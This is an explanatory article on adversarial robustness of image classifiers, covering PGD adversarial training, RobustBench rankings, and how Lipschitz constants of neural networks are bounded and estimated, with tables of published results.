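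This rule decides first place on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* ranks models by AutoAttack alone and puts MeanSparse first. MeanSparse is an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. It scores 75.28% at 8/255, but a BPDA attack reduces that to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second, behind the network it was added to. That network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The original model from Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th.

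All top ten entries contain an adversarially trained network. Two combine it with a second, more accurate classifier, and two others add MeanSparse. The rest differ from the original method mainly in data, network size and loss. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added images from a generative model to the training set, while *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) also changed the loss. Lower in the ranking, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) changed the training procedure and used no additional images. In the network names below, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the factor by which the layers are widened.

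| Entry | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | none | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* | training procedure | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 20 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
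| *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | loss, 20 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 50 million generated images, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images, larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first three rows use the same network and no extra images, so better training procedures account for most of a 14-point gain. (The TRADES entry uses a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.) Generated images seem to have made the next large difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the network trained with 20 million generated ones does about 9 points better than the best row without them, even though it has fewer layers. The changed loss in the fifth row adds only 0.42 points to the fourth row's result. The entries also differ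 in other details, so these are not controlled experiments, but they show that "adversarial training" is too vague a name for a baseline, because a new defence that beats the 2017 version by 10 points may still be worse than the same network trained with a later version.

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the top CIFAR-10 score in *VanillaBench* is 87.28%, again from MeanSparse. On ImageNet, which contains full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. The best listed ImageNet model combines MeanSparse with Swin-L, a large vision transformer, and has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy may be slightly too high, since BPDA attacks lowered MeanSparse's scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-100 drop as 44.78% to 42.25%.

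The leaderboard is also out of date. As of July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024, according to *VanillaBench*. It lacks at least one stronger ImageNet result from that year. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion images. The model beat the previous ImageNet records by 11.4 points in ℓ∞, 14.2 in ℓ2 and 12.9 in ℓ1, which measures the sum of all the changes. This raised the ℓ∞ record from about 59.6% to about 71%. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had listed the difficulty of adversarial training at ImageNet scale as one of its main limitations.

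Researchers now also use PGD to attack models that take both images and text. Fox and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets. They did not adversarially train either model, so their results don't show how well PGD works as a training method. In classification, where PGD training began, its position has changed little. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, still describe adversarial training as the most widely used defence.

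### How universal is PGD?

Mądry and colleagues took their restart experiment as evidence that PGD was in some sense a "universal" attack among those that use only gradients. They therefore hoped that a network that resisted PGD would also resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches".

For networks trained with strong PGD attacks, this has held up fairly well on the norm and budget used in training. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack in AutoAttack left 44.28% accuracy, less than 3 points below the reported score. The MNIST network is a slight exception. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 88.56%, while the gradient-based APGD reduced it only to 90.57%. A stronger result from a gradient-free attack is one of the five signs of gradient masking, though a difference of 2 points suggests a mild case.

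The claim is false for networks in general. The model that kept 89.48% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but 0% under an attack with another loss was not robust. Resistance to PGD is good evidence of robustness only when the loss around each image is regular enough for PGD to work. Training on strong PGD attacks seems to produce that regularity, but a new defence may not.

Robustness also depends heavily on the attack budget ε. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other values of ε and found that accuracy was as good or better at smaller budgets, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded the training budget of 0.3. A network trained for one budget can therefore be nearly useless against an attacker who uses a slightly larger one.

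Robustness in one norm only partly carries over to others. The MNIST network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, yet it still had fairly good accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. This result may overstate its robustness, because gradient attacks are not the strongest ones on that network. Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier work, concluded that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection in other norms. The design of the network can help. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the patch-cutting first layer of several ImageNet models with a short series of convolutions. Together with changes to the training, this improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

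Many harmless changes lie outside all of these budgets. Adding 10/255 to every colour value makes a photograph slightly brighter but exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Moving the picture one pixel to the side can change the values along a sharp edge by most of their range. A person would hardly notice either change, and a network's robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure how it responds to them. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that better measures of visual similarity were still needed. RobustBench tests common corruptions separately, using the CIFAR-10-C dataset.

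Even within the budget, there is no proof that PGD is universal. Mądry and colleagues compared their restriction to gradient attacks with cryptography's restriction to attackers with polynomial computing time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This comparison is generous to PGD, because the cryptographic restriction covers every efficient method, including undiscovered ones, whereas a restriction to gradients leaves out Square Attack, which anyone can run on an ordinary computer. A better attack could still reduce the 73.71% at the top of the leaderboard.

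## How is a network's Lipschitz constant estimated?

The Lipschitz constant depends only on the network, whereas robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. Computing the constant exactly is impractical for a large network, so most published values are estimates. An upper bound is a value that the true constant provably does not exceed. A lower bound is a rate of change observed in the network's output, so the true constant is at least that large. Averages over test images describe how the network typically behaves near the data, but they don't limit how it behaves near any particular image.

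### Why the exact constant is out of reach

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = M₂·ReLU(M₁x), the Jacobian at a given input is M₂DM₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of M₂DM₁ over all the on-off patterns that inputs can produce. A hundred hidden neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

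Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the largest value is NP-hard even for these small networks. They showed that a fast method could also be used to maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. For ReLU networks with three layers, guaranteeing an answer within any fixed factor of the true constant is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, even for deep networks with a single input and a single output, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21, an error of about 5%, unless P = NP. This is because a deep network can fold the interval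 from 0 to 1 repeatedly. After n folds it has 2ⁿ straight pieces, any of which could be the steepest. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends the hardness results to networks that can only compute convex functions.

These theorems all concern the worst case, but exact computation is possible for small networks. LipMIP, a method by Jordan and Dimakis, treats the on-off state of each neuron as a variable in an integer program and finds the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant over a bounded region. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) classifies this method and its successors as exponential-time algorithms.

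### Upper bounds

The cheapest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. As with the two linear layers in the first section, it can be far too high when there is a ReLU in between. Suppose a network with two inputs starts with the layer diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. A ReLU follows, and then the layer diag(0.1, 10). Each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100. But the second layer undoes the scaling of the first:

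- first output: 0.1 · ReLU(10x₁) = ReLU(x₁)
- second output: 10 · ReLU(0.1x₂) = ReLU(x₂)

The whole network computes a ReLU, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Three copies in a row would still have a constant of 1, but the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be a million.

The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out pointing along the direction that the next layer stretches most. A ReLU layer in between can do little to line them up, because it can only keep or remove individual coordinates. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the effect for random directions, assuming that each layer stretches one direction much more than all others. In wide networks, the product is then too high by a factor of at least about π for every ReLU layer. With five linear layers and four ReLU layers, that makes π⁴, or nearly 100. Real layers are not random, but Scaman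 and Virmaux used the same idea in a method called SeqLip, which takes the alignment of neighbouring layers into account. For AlexNet it lowered the estimated bound from 36 million to 5.5 million. (Szegedy and colleagues' much lower product for AlexNet came from different weights.)

Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, usually gives tighter bounds. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It compares two inputs that differ by Δx and produce outputs that differ by Δf. For each neuron i, let aᵢ be the difference going into the ReLU and bᵢ the difference coming out. A ReLU's slope is never below 0 or above 1, so bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, and bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the smallest number ρ, together with weights λᵢ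 ≥ 0, for which

‖Δf‖² + 2 · Σ λᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ · ‖Δx‖²

holds for all values of Δx and the bᵢ, including combinations that no real pair of inputs produces. For a real pair the sum cannot be negative, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

In the example with the diagonal layers, the weights 0.01 and 100 allow ρ = 1, so LipSDP gives the true constant. A variant, LipSDP-Layer, needs less computation because it uses a single weight for all the neurons in a layer. Its best bound for this network is about 50, half the product.

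LipSDP can also be loose. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP and the product both give 2. The semidefinite program allows both neurons to be on at once, although no input turns both on.

The same example weakens some of the evidence for LipSDP's accuracy. On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and another competing method. They also concluded that LipSDP's bounds almost equalled the true constants, because the bounds were close to a "naive lower bound", the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), however, this norm is also 2, twice the true constant. It is therefore not always a lower bound for ReLU networks, and being close to it does not prove that an estimate is tight.

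The LipSDP-Network version adds constraints on pairs of neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that counterexamples to this version exist and uses one weight per neuron instead.

LipSDP's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. For networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues computed the bound in 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. They split deep networks into pieces of a few layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. The largest network they timed had 50,000 hidden neurons, fewer than the 65,536 values that a single convolution with 64 filters can produce from one CIFAR-10 image.

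Newer methods scale better with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) replaces the one large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The method can also bound the local constant within a chosen region. If a neuron stays on throughout that region, its slope there is exactly 1, and if it stays off, its slope is 0, so the bound has to allow for fewer possible slopes. In their experiments, the local bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre as the region shrank. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), the amount of computation is still a problem for the full semidefinite approach when a network is part of a larger control system.

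### Lower bounds and CLEVER

Lower bounds are much easier to obtain. For any two inputs, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound. The norm of the Jacobian at any single input is also a lower bound. It is harder to find inputs that give a bound close to the true constant.

Scaman and Virmaux compared upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of two kinds of ten-layer network. One had only two inputs, so they could search a fine grid and come very close to the true constant. The other was a small convolutional network trained on MNIST.

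| Estimate | Type | Two-input network | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | upper bound | 19,248 | 4,500,000 |
| SeqLip (fast version) | approximate upper bound | 2,463 | 820,000 |
| Grid search | lower bound, nearly exact | 17.1 | not feasible |
| Simulated annealing (random search) | lower bound | 5.77 | 107.8 |
| Data points only | lower bound | 10.04 | 38.26 |

For the two-input network, the product was over 1,000 times too high, while the estimate from simulated annealing was only a third of the true value. The MNIST network's constant could be anywhere from 108 to the millions. Scaman and Virmaux thought 108 was probably too low, since annealing had already done badly with two inputs and this network has 784.

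Gradient ascent on the Jacobian's norm doesn't help estimate a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant. The Jacobian changes only when a neuron switches on or off, so the gradient of its norm is zero almost everywhere.

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, uses statistics to estimate how much a random search has missed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it to estimate how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example without running an attack. It works as follows:

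1. Choose a wrong class and take the margin between it and the predicted class as the function to study.
2. Pick 1,024 random points in a ball around the image, compute the gradient of the margin at each and keep the largest gradient norm. For ℓ∞ distances, the right norm for the gradient is ℓ1, which is why the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ had an ℓ∞ constant of 3 + 4 = 7.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
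4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the margin at the image by this estimate to get the robustness score, which is capped at the radius of the ball.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples settles into a stable distribution, it must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family suits the gradient norms of a Lipschitz function because its distributions, like those norms, have a finite upper limit. In almost all of Weng and colleagues' cases, a statistical test did not reject the fitted distribution.

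The largest sampled gradient norm is a true lower bound on the constant, but CLEVER's extrapolation from it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In Weng and colleagues' own results, the estimate was sometimes too low. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, they ran an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the network predict the class it had considered least likely. For 25% of the images, the attack succeeded at a shorter distance than the CLEVER score, which would be impossible if the estimated constant were at least as large as the true one. The same happened for 4% of the images on the two other ImageNet networks.

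Gradient masking can make the error much larger. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) considers an ordinary, vulnerable network with every input pixel rounded to one of 255 levels. The function is then flat except at the steps between levels, where it jumps. Replacing each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp makes the function Lipschitz, as CLEVER requires, but the random points where CLEVER samples gradients almost never fall on a ramp. CLEVER therefore finds only zero gradients and gives the vulnerable network a high score, which shows that its estimate of a bound is not a guaranteed bound.

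*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) responded by combining CLEVER with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This works if the evaluator knows which component hides the gradient. Goodfellow also warned that ordinary rounding errors can hide the gradient, and CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened.

### The empirical Lipschitz constant

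Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used a simpler estimate to compare training methods. Their empirical Lipschitz constant for n test images x₁, …, xₙ is

(1/n) · Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞

where the maximum is over all x′ within an ℓ∞ distance of ε from xᵢ. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. If a perturbation of 0.02 raises one output by 1.5, lowers another by 2.5 and leaves the rest alone, the ratio is 4/0.02 = 200.

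The search for the maximum works like PGD, but its ten steps of size ε/5 follow the gradient of the ratio instead of the loss. Unlike the Jacobian's norm, this ratio changes smoothly between the points where neurons switch on or off, so its gradient can guide the search. The search may still stop short of the maximum and give an estimate that is too low. Like PGD, it can also fail on networks with masked gradients.

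Every pair includes the test image, so the ratio measures the average slope between that image and x′. It can therefore miss a short, steep stretch between them. Suppose an output is flat up to a distance of 0.02 from the test image and then rises by 1 over the next 0.001. The slope there is 1,000, but the ratio is at most 1/0.021, or about 48. This matters less than it seems, because whether the prediction changes depends on the total change in output from the original image.

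Averaging the ratios also hides how much they vary between images. If the ratio is 10 for nine images and 910 for the tenth, the average is 100, the same as for a network with a ratio of 100 at every image. The first network may be robust on nine images and very fragile on the tenth. The average doesn't cover inputs far from the test set, where the function may be much steeper.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

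The choice of norms alone can change the result by two orders of magnitude. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the constant in Yang and colleagues' norms can be anywhere from one to √3,072 · √10 ≈ 175 times the ℓ2 constant. The factor depends on the network, but Fazlyab and colleagues give general inequalities for turning an ℓ2 upper bound into a bound in other norms. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) also mentions an extension of LipSDP that gives upper bounds for Yang and colleagues' pair of norms. The constant also depends on the pixel scale, and is 255 times as large with pixels from 0 to 1 as it is for the same network with pixels from 0 to 255.

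Increasing the search radius can raise the true maximum around each image but never lower it. Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for a subset of ImageNet, so their results for different datasets are not directly comparable.

The estimate also depends on whether f outputs logits or probabilities. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so converting logits to probabilities at least halves the ℓ2 constant. The reduction can be far greater for images the network classifies with near certainty, because their probabilities barely change even when the logits change a lot. Two sets of probabilities can also differ by at most 2 in ℓ1, so for a perturbation of 0.031 the ratio cannot exceed about 65, a limit that does not apply to logits. Yang and colleagues describe f only as the continuous function behind the classifier's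 decision, which could mean either.

Taking the maximum estimate over a set of images never gives a lower constant than taking the average, and a thorough search gives a higher estimate than a weak one. A low published constant may therefore result from a smooth network or from a weak search.

### The scaling problem

Comparing the Lipschitz constants of two networks can be misleading even when both are measured in the same way. Dividing the weights and biases of a network's last layer by ten makes the Lipschitz constant of its logits ten times smaller, but it changes no prediction, even on adversarial examples, so the network is no more robust.

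Cross-entropy depends on the size of the logits. With two classes, the loss on a correctly classified image is about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and about 0.000000002 at a margin of 20. Training can therefore lower the loss by enlarging the logits of images the network already classifies correctly, which raises the Lipschitz constant without moving the decision boundary. A training method that keeps logits small will produce a lower constant for the same reason.

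The constant is informative only when read together with the margin. The margin can't shrink by more than the ℓ1 change in the logits, so if the search for Yang and colleagues' empirical constant found the true maximum ratio for an image, dividing the margin by that ratio would give a safe ℓ∞ radius, up to the search radius ε.

For example, a network with a margin of 10 and a ratio of 500 at some image has a safe radius of 0.02, provided ε is at least that large. A network with a margin of 1 and a ratio of 100 has a safe radius of only 0.01, although its ratio is one fifth as large.

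Each image's margin has to be divided by its own ratio before averaging. Suppose one image has a margin of 10 and a ratio of 100, while another has a margin of 1 and a ratio of 1,000. With a large enough search radius, their safe radii are 0.1 and 0.001. Dividing the average margin of 5.5 by the average ratio of 550 gives 0.01, which is ten times too small for the first image and ten times too large for the second.

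## How does PGD adversarial training change the estimated Lipschitz constant?

PGD adversarial training makes the empirical Lipschitz constant much smaller. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). They trained each network in several ways and measured its robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD, using the same ℓ∞ radius as in their search for the constant.

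| Dataset | Radius | Standard training | PGD training | Reduction factor | TRADES, weight 3 | TRADES, weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 67.25 | 8.84 | 7.6 | 7.83 | 2.87 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 23.06 | 6.09 | 3.8 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 149.82 | 16.51 | 9.1 | 10.15 | 5.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 425.71 | 26.23 | 16 | 22.42 | 13.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 32,228.51 | 287.97 | 112 | 396.67 | 200.90 |

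As the estimated Lipschitz constant fell, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 43.51% on CIFAR-10, from 2.66% to 54.17% on SVHN and from 7.89% to 82.25% on Restricted ImageNet.

For CIFAR-10, a constant of 425.71 means that the outputs change by at most 13.2 in total within the radius of 0.031, averaged over the test images, although the search may have missed larger changes. After PGD training, this limit falls to 0.81. The outputs are almost certainly logits, because with probabilities, an average ratio of 32,228 on Restricted ImageNet would require perturbations as small as 0.00006, and the search moved in steps of 0.001.

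Smaller logits may therefore explain some of the fall, but they can't explain all of it. Dividing the standard CIFAR-10 network's logits by 16 would give it about the same constant as the PGD-trained network while leaving its robust accuracy at zero.

The TRADES results fit the same pattern. A higher weight on its penalty for changed predictions gave a lower constant on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, weights of 1, 3 and 6 gave constants of 28.01, 22.42 and 13.05, with robust accuracies of 43.66%, 46.63% and 48.58%. But a higher weight did not always improve robust accuracy. On the smaller MNIST network, raising the weight from 3 to 6 cut the constant by almost two thirds, but robust accuracy fell from 96.66% to 93.68%.

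Yang and colleagues also tried adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With PGD training, the estimated Lipschitz constant fell from 16.51 to 11.68 on SVHN but rose from 26.23 to 31.59 on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy barely changed. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts their statement that dropout lowered the constant for all methods.

### Does a lower constant mean more robustness?

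The CIFAR-10 results include ten networks, ordered here by estimated Lipschitz constant. Robust self-training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images. Gradient regularisation penalises a large gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and local linearity regularisation penalises a loss that curves near the image.

| Training method | Empirical constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
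|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| Robust self-training, weight 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| Robust self-training, weight 1 | 23.15 | 84.61% | 40.89% |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 23.80 | 83.87% | 41.75% |
| PGD adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
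| Local linearity regularisation | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| Standard training | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that local smoothness is mostly correlated with robust accuracy. This is reasonable across the whole table, where the steepest network is the least robust and the smoothest is the most robust. But the correlation depends on the networks that did not train on attacked images. Among the seven that did, the rank correlation between a low Lipschitz constant and high robust accuracy is only about 0.1. In robust self-training, giving the attacked images more weight raised both the constant and the robust accuracy.

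Gradient regularisation is the clearest counterexample. Its Lipschitz constant is within 10% of the PGD-trained network's and within 2% of the one for TRADES with a weight of 1, but it has half their robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularisation gave a lower constant than TRADES with a weight of 1 (887 against 2,145) but also lower robust accuracy (62.14% against 79.90%).

The most likely explanation is the margin. For a CIFAR-10 image whose ratio equals the gradient-regularised network's average of 28.53, an attack can change the logits by at most 28.53 × 0.031 = 0.88 in total, if the search found the true maximum. It can then overturn a correct prediction only if the margin is below 0.88, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of at most 71%. The attack overturned correct predictions on 59% of the test images. Either the network had small margins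 on most of those images, or their ratios were well above the average (or above what the search found). The averages don't show which, but small margins seem plausible because this network fitted its training images less well than the others, with 94.9% clean accuracy on them against at least 98.9%.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a large margin alone is no better a guide to robustness. In their two-class example, the margin is A − nt at a distance t from the image in some direction. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the loss at the image is about 0.00005, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.01.

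No CIFAR-10 network in the table has both a high constant and high robust accuracy, so smoothness may still matter despite the counterexample from gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation could also still work as a defence. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports nearly state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet from penalising only the gradient norm at unaltered images, although the result depended critically on smooth activation functions.

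More recent work on training directly for a small local constant has had mixed results. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), such training added almost no robustness on datasets other than MNIST when the network had an ordinary softmax output. Replacing that output with a classifier that compares distances to learned prototypes had a clearer effect. A possible explanation is the argument in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) that the constant matters only through the loss, by influencing how the loss distributes penalties over the training examples. A penalty on the constant that leaves the network free to shrink its margins may achieve very little.

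### Upper bounds and hard training examples

The empirical constant covers only the neighbourhoods of test images, and upper bounds on the global constant can behave quite differently. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) computed such bounds for ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD on parts of CIFAR-10.

They first ranked the training images by difficulty, measured as each image's loss under attack averaged over all training epochs. The easiest images in a class look very similar, while the hardest are diverse, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled. They then trained separate networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest images, with equal numbers from each class, and bounded each network's Lipschitz constant with Scaman and Virmaux's method.

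| Training images | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ2, ε = 0.75 | ℓ2, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 59,100 | 60,600 | 145,400 | 33,400 | 36,700 | 29,100 |
| Random 10,000 | 289,800 | 799,600 | 936,300 | 300,100 | 312,800 | 393,400 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 724,200 | 1,176,000 | 5,672,400 | 606,200 | 800,600 | 775,500 |

Image difficulty has a large and consistent effect on the bound. At ε = 8/255, the bound for the hardest images is 39 times the bound for the easiest. The attack budget ε has a less consistent effect. With ℓ∞ attacks, the bound rises with ε in every row, and for the hardest images it becomes almost eight times larger between 2/255 and 8/255. With ℓ2 attacks, it changes little, and for both the easiest and the hardest images it is lower at ε = 1 than at 0.75. The ℓ2 budgets only span a factor of two, so they are a weaker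 test of the budget's effect.

All the networks in the comparison were trained on attacked images, so these results show only how the bound varies within adversarial training. They are not evidence that adversarial training raises the bound compared with standard training.

Liu and colleagues also tracked the bound at ε = 8/255. It rose throughout training for all three sets of images, and fastest for the hardest set. They attribute this to PGD training fitting the easy images first and the hard ones late. In a run on the whole training set, the loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, while the error on attacked test images rose.

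*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same sequence. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and to fall rapidly on the test set. Accuracy on the easiest images stayed the same. Both changes were larger at larger values of ε. Removing hard images from training improved robust accuracy more than it improved clean accuracy in standard training.

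Lee and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why attacks make hard images matter more in training. Suppose an easy image has a score of 5 and a hard one has a score of 1, and an attack can lower either by 1. An image's weight in the training update depends on how far the probability of the correct class is below 1. The attack raises this shortfall from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard image, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for the easy one. The update therefore shifts towards hard images, and a larger attack budget shifts it further. The experiments tracked accuracy, not Lipschitz constants, so they support the account of what happens late in training but don't test whether the network becomes steeper.

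Liu and colleagues support the link to steepness with a theorem for networks with two classes and outputs between −1 and 1. When the network has many more weights than there are training examples or inputs, the theorem says approximately that

L ≥ (γ/128) · √(nm / (b · c · log(4WJ/γ))), where γ = σ² + h² − C

Here n is the number of training examples, m the number of inputs and b the number of weights. σ² measures how unpredictable the labels are, as a proxy for difficulty. C is the mean squared error on the attacked training examples, and h is a lower bound on how much the output varies within the budget. The remaining constants describe the spread of the data (c), the range of the weights (W) and the network's sensitivity to those weights (J).

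The argument depends on the assumption that, when data is high-dimensional, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most of it. Such a function cannot fit labels that vary unpredictably from one image to the next, so a network that does fit them must have a large Lipschitz constant. Harder examples raise σ², a larger budget can raise h, and further training lowers C, all of which raise the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

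The theorem is more useful for the direction it predicts than for the size of its bound. With 10,000 images, 3,072 inputs and the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, √(nm/b) is about 1.7. Since γ is at most 2, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below about 0.03 unless the other constants are very small. The measured upper bounds range from tens of thousands to millions. The true constant lies between these bounds and does not necessarily rise when both of them do. The rise in the upper bound during training may also partly reflect growing logits.

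### How the local average can fall while the global bound rises

A one-dimensional example shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose a network must output +1 at the point 0 and −1 at the point 0.2. A straight line between them has a slope of 10. Now suppose an attacker can move each point by up to 0.05, and the network must give the same output throughout each interval. Its output must stay flat until 0.05 and be flat again from 0.15, so it must fall by 2 over a distance of 0.1. The slope near each data point has dropped from 10 to 0, but the steepest slope has doubled to 20. If the attacker could move each point by up to 0.09, the steepest slope would be 100.

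Image datasets leave more room between classes than this. According to Yang and colleagues, the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 shrinks the gap between the ε-boxes around them from 0.196 to 0.149, which requires a slope only about 31% steeper. Over the same range, the bound for random images in Liu and colleagues' experiment more than tripled. The geometry of the data therefore explains why some increase might be necessary, but not why the bound increased that much.

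Much of the difference may come from the bound. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that the product of the layers' spectral norms does not depend on the data. Training can make a network flatter around real images without changing this product, for example by changing how closely the directions one layer stretches align with those the next layer stretches.

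In small networks, PGD training seems to lower the global bound as well as the local average. On MNIST networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues obtained lower LipSDP bounds after PGD training than after standard training. For large networks, the bounds are so loose that it is hard to tell whether the true global constant rises or falls.

The local improvement also remains despite the late rise in the upper bound. By the end of training, Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its attacked training images, so it had probably fitted many of the hard ones. Its empirical constant on test images was still a sixteenth of the standard network's.

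### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements mostly agree that robust training lowers local constants, but few are of PGD-trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani compared a standard network with one trained for robustness by keeping its Jacobian small, computing upper bounds on the local constant within radii from 1/256 to 1/2. At every radius, the robustly trained network had a lower average bound and a lower failure rate under attack. Since these are guaranteed upper bounds, a weak search cannot explain the result.

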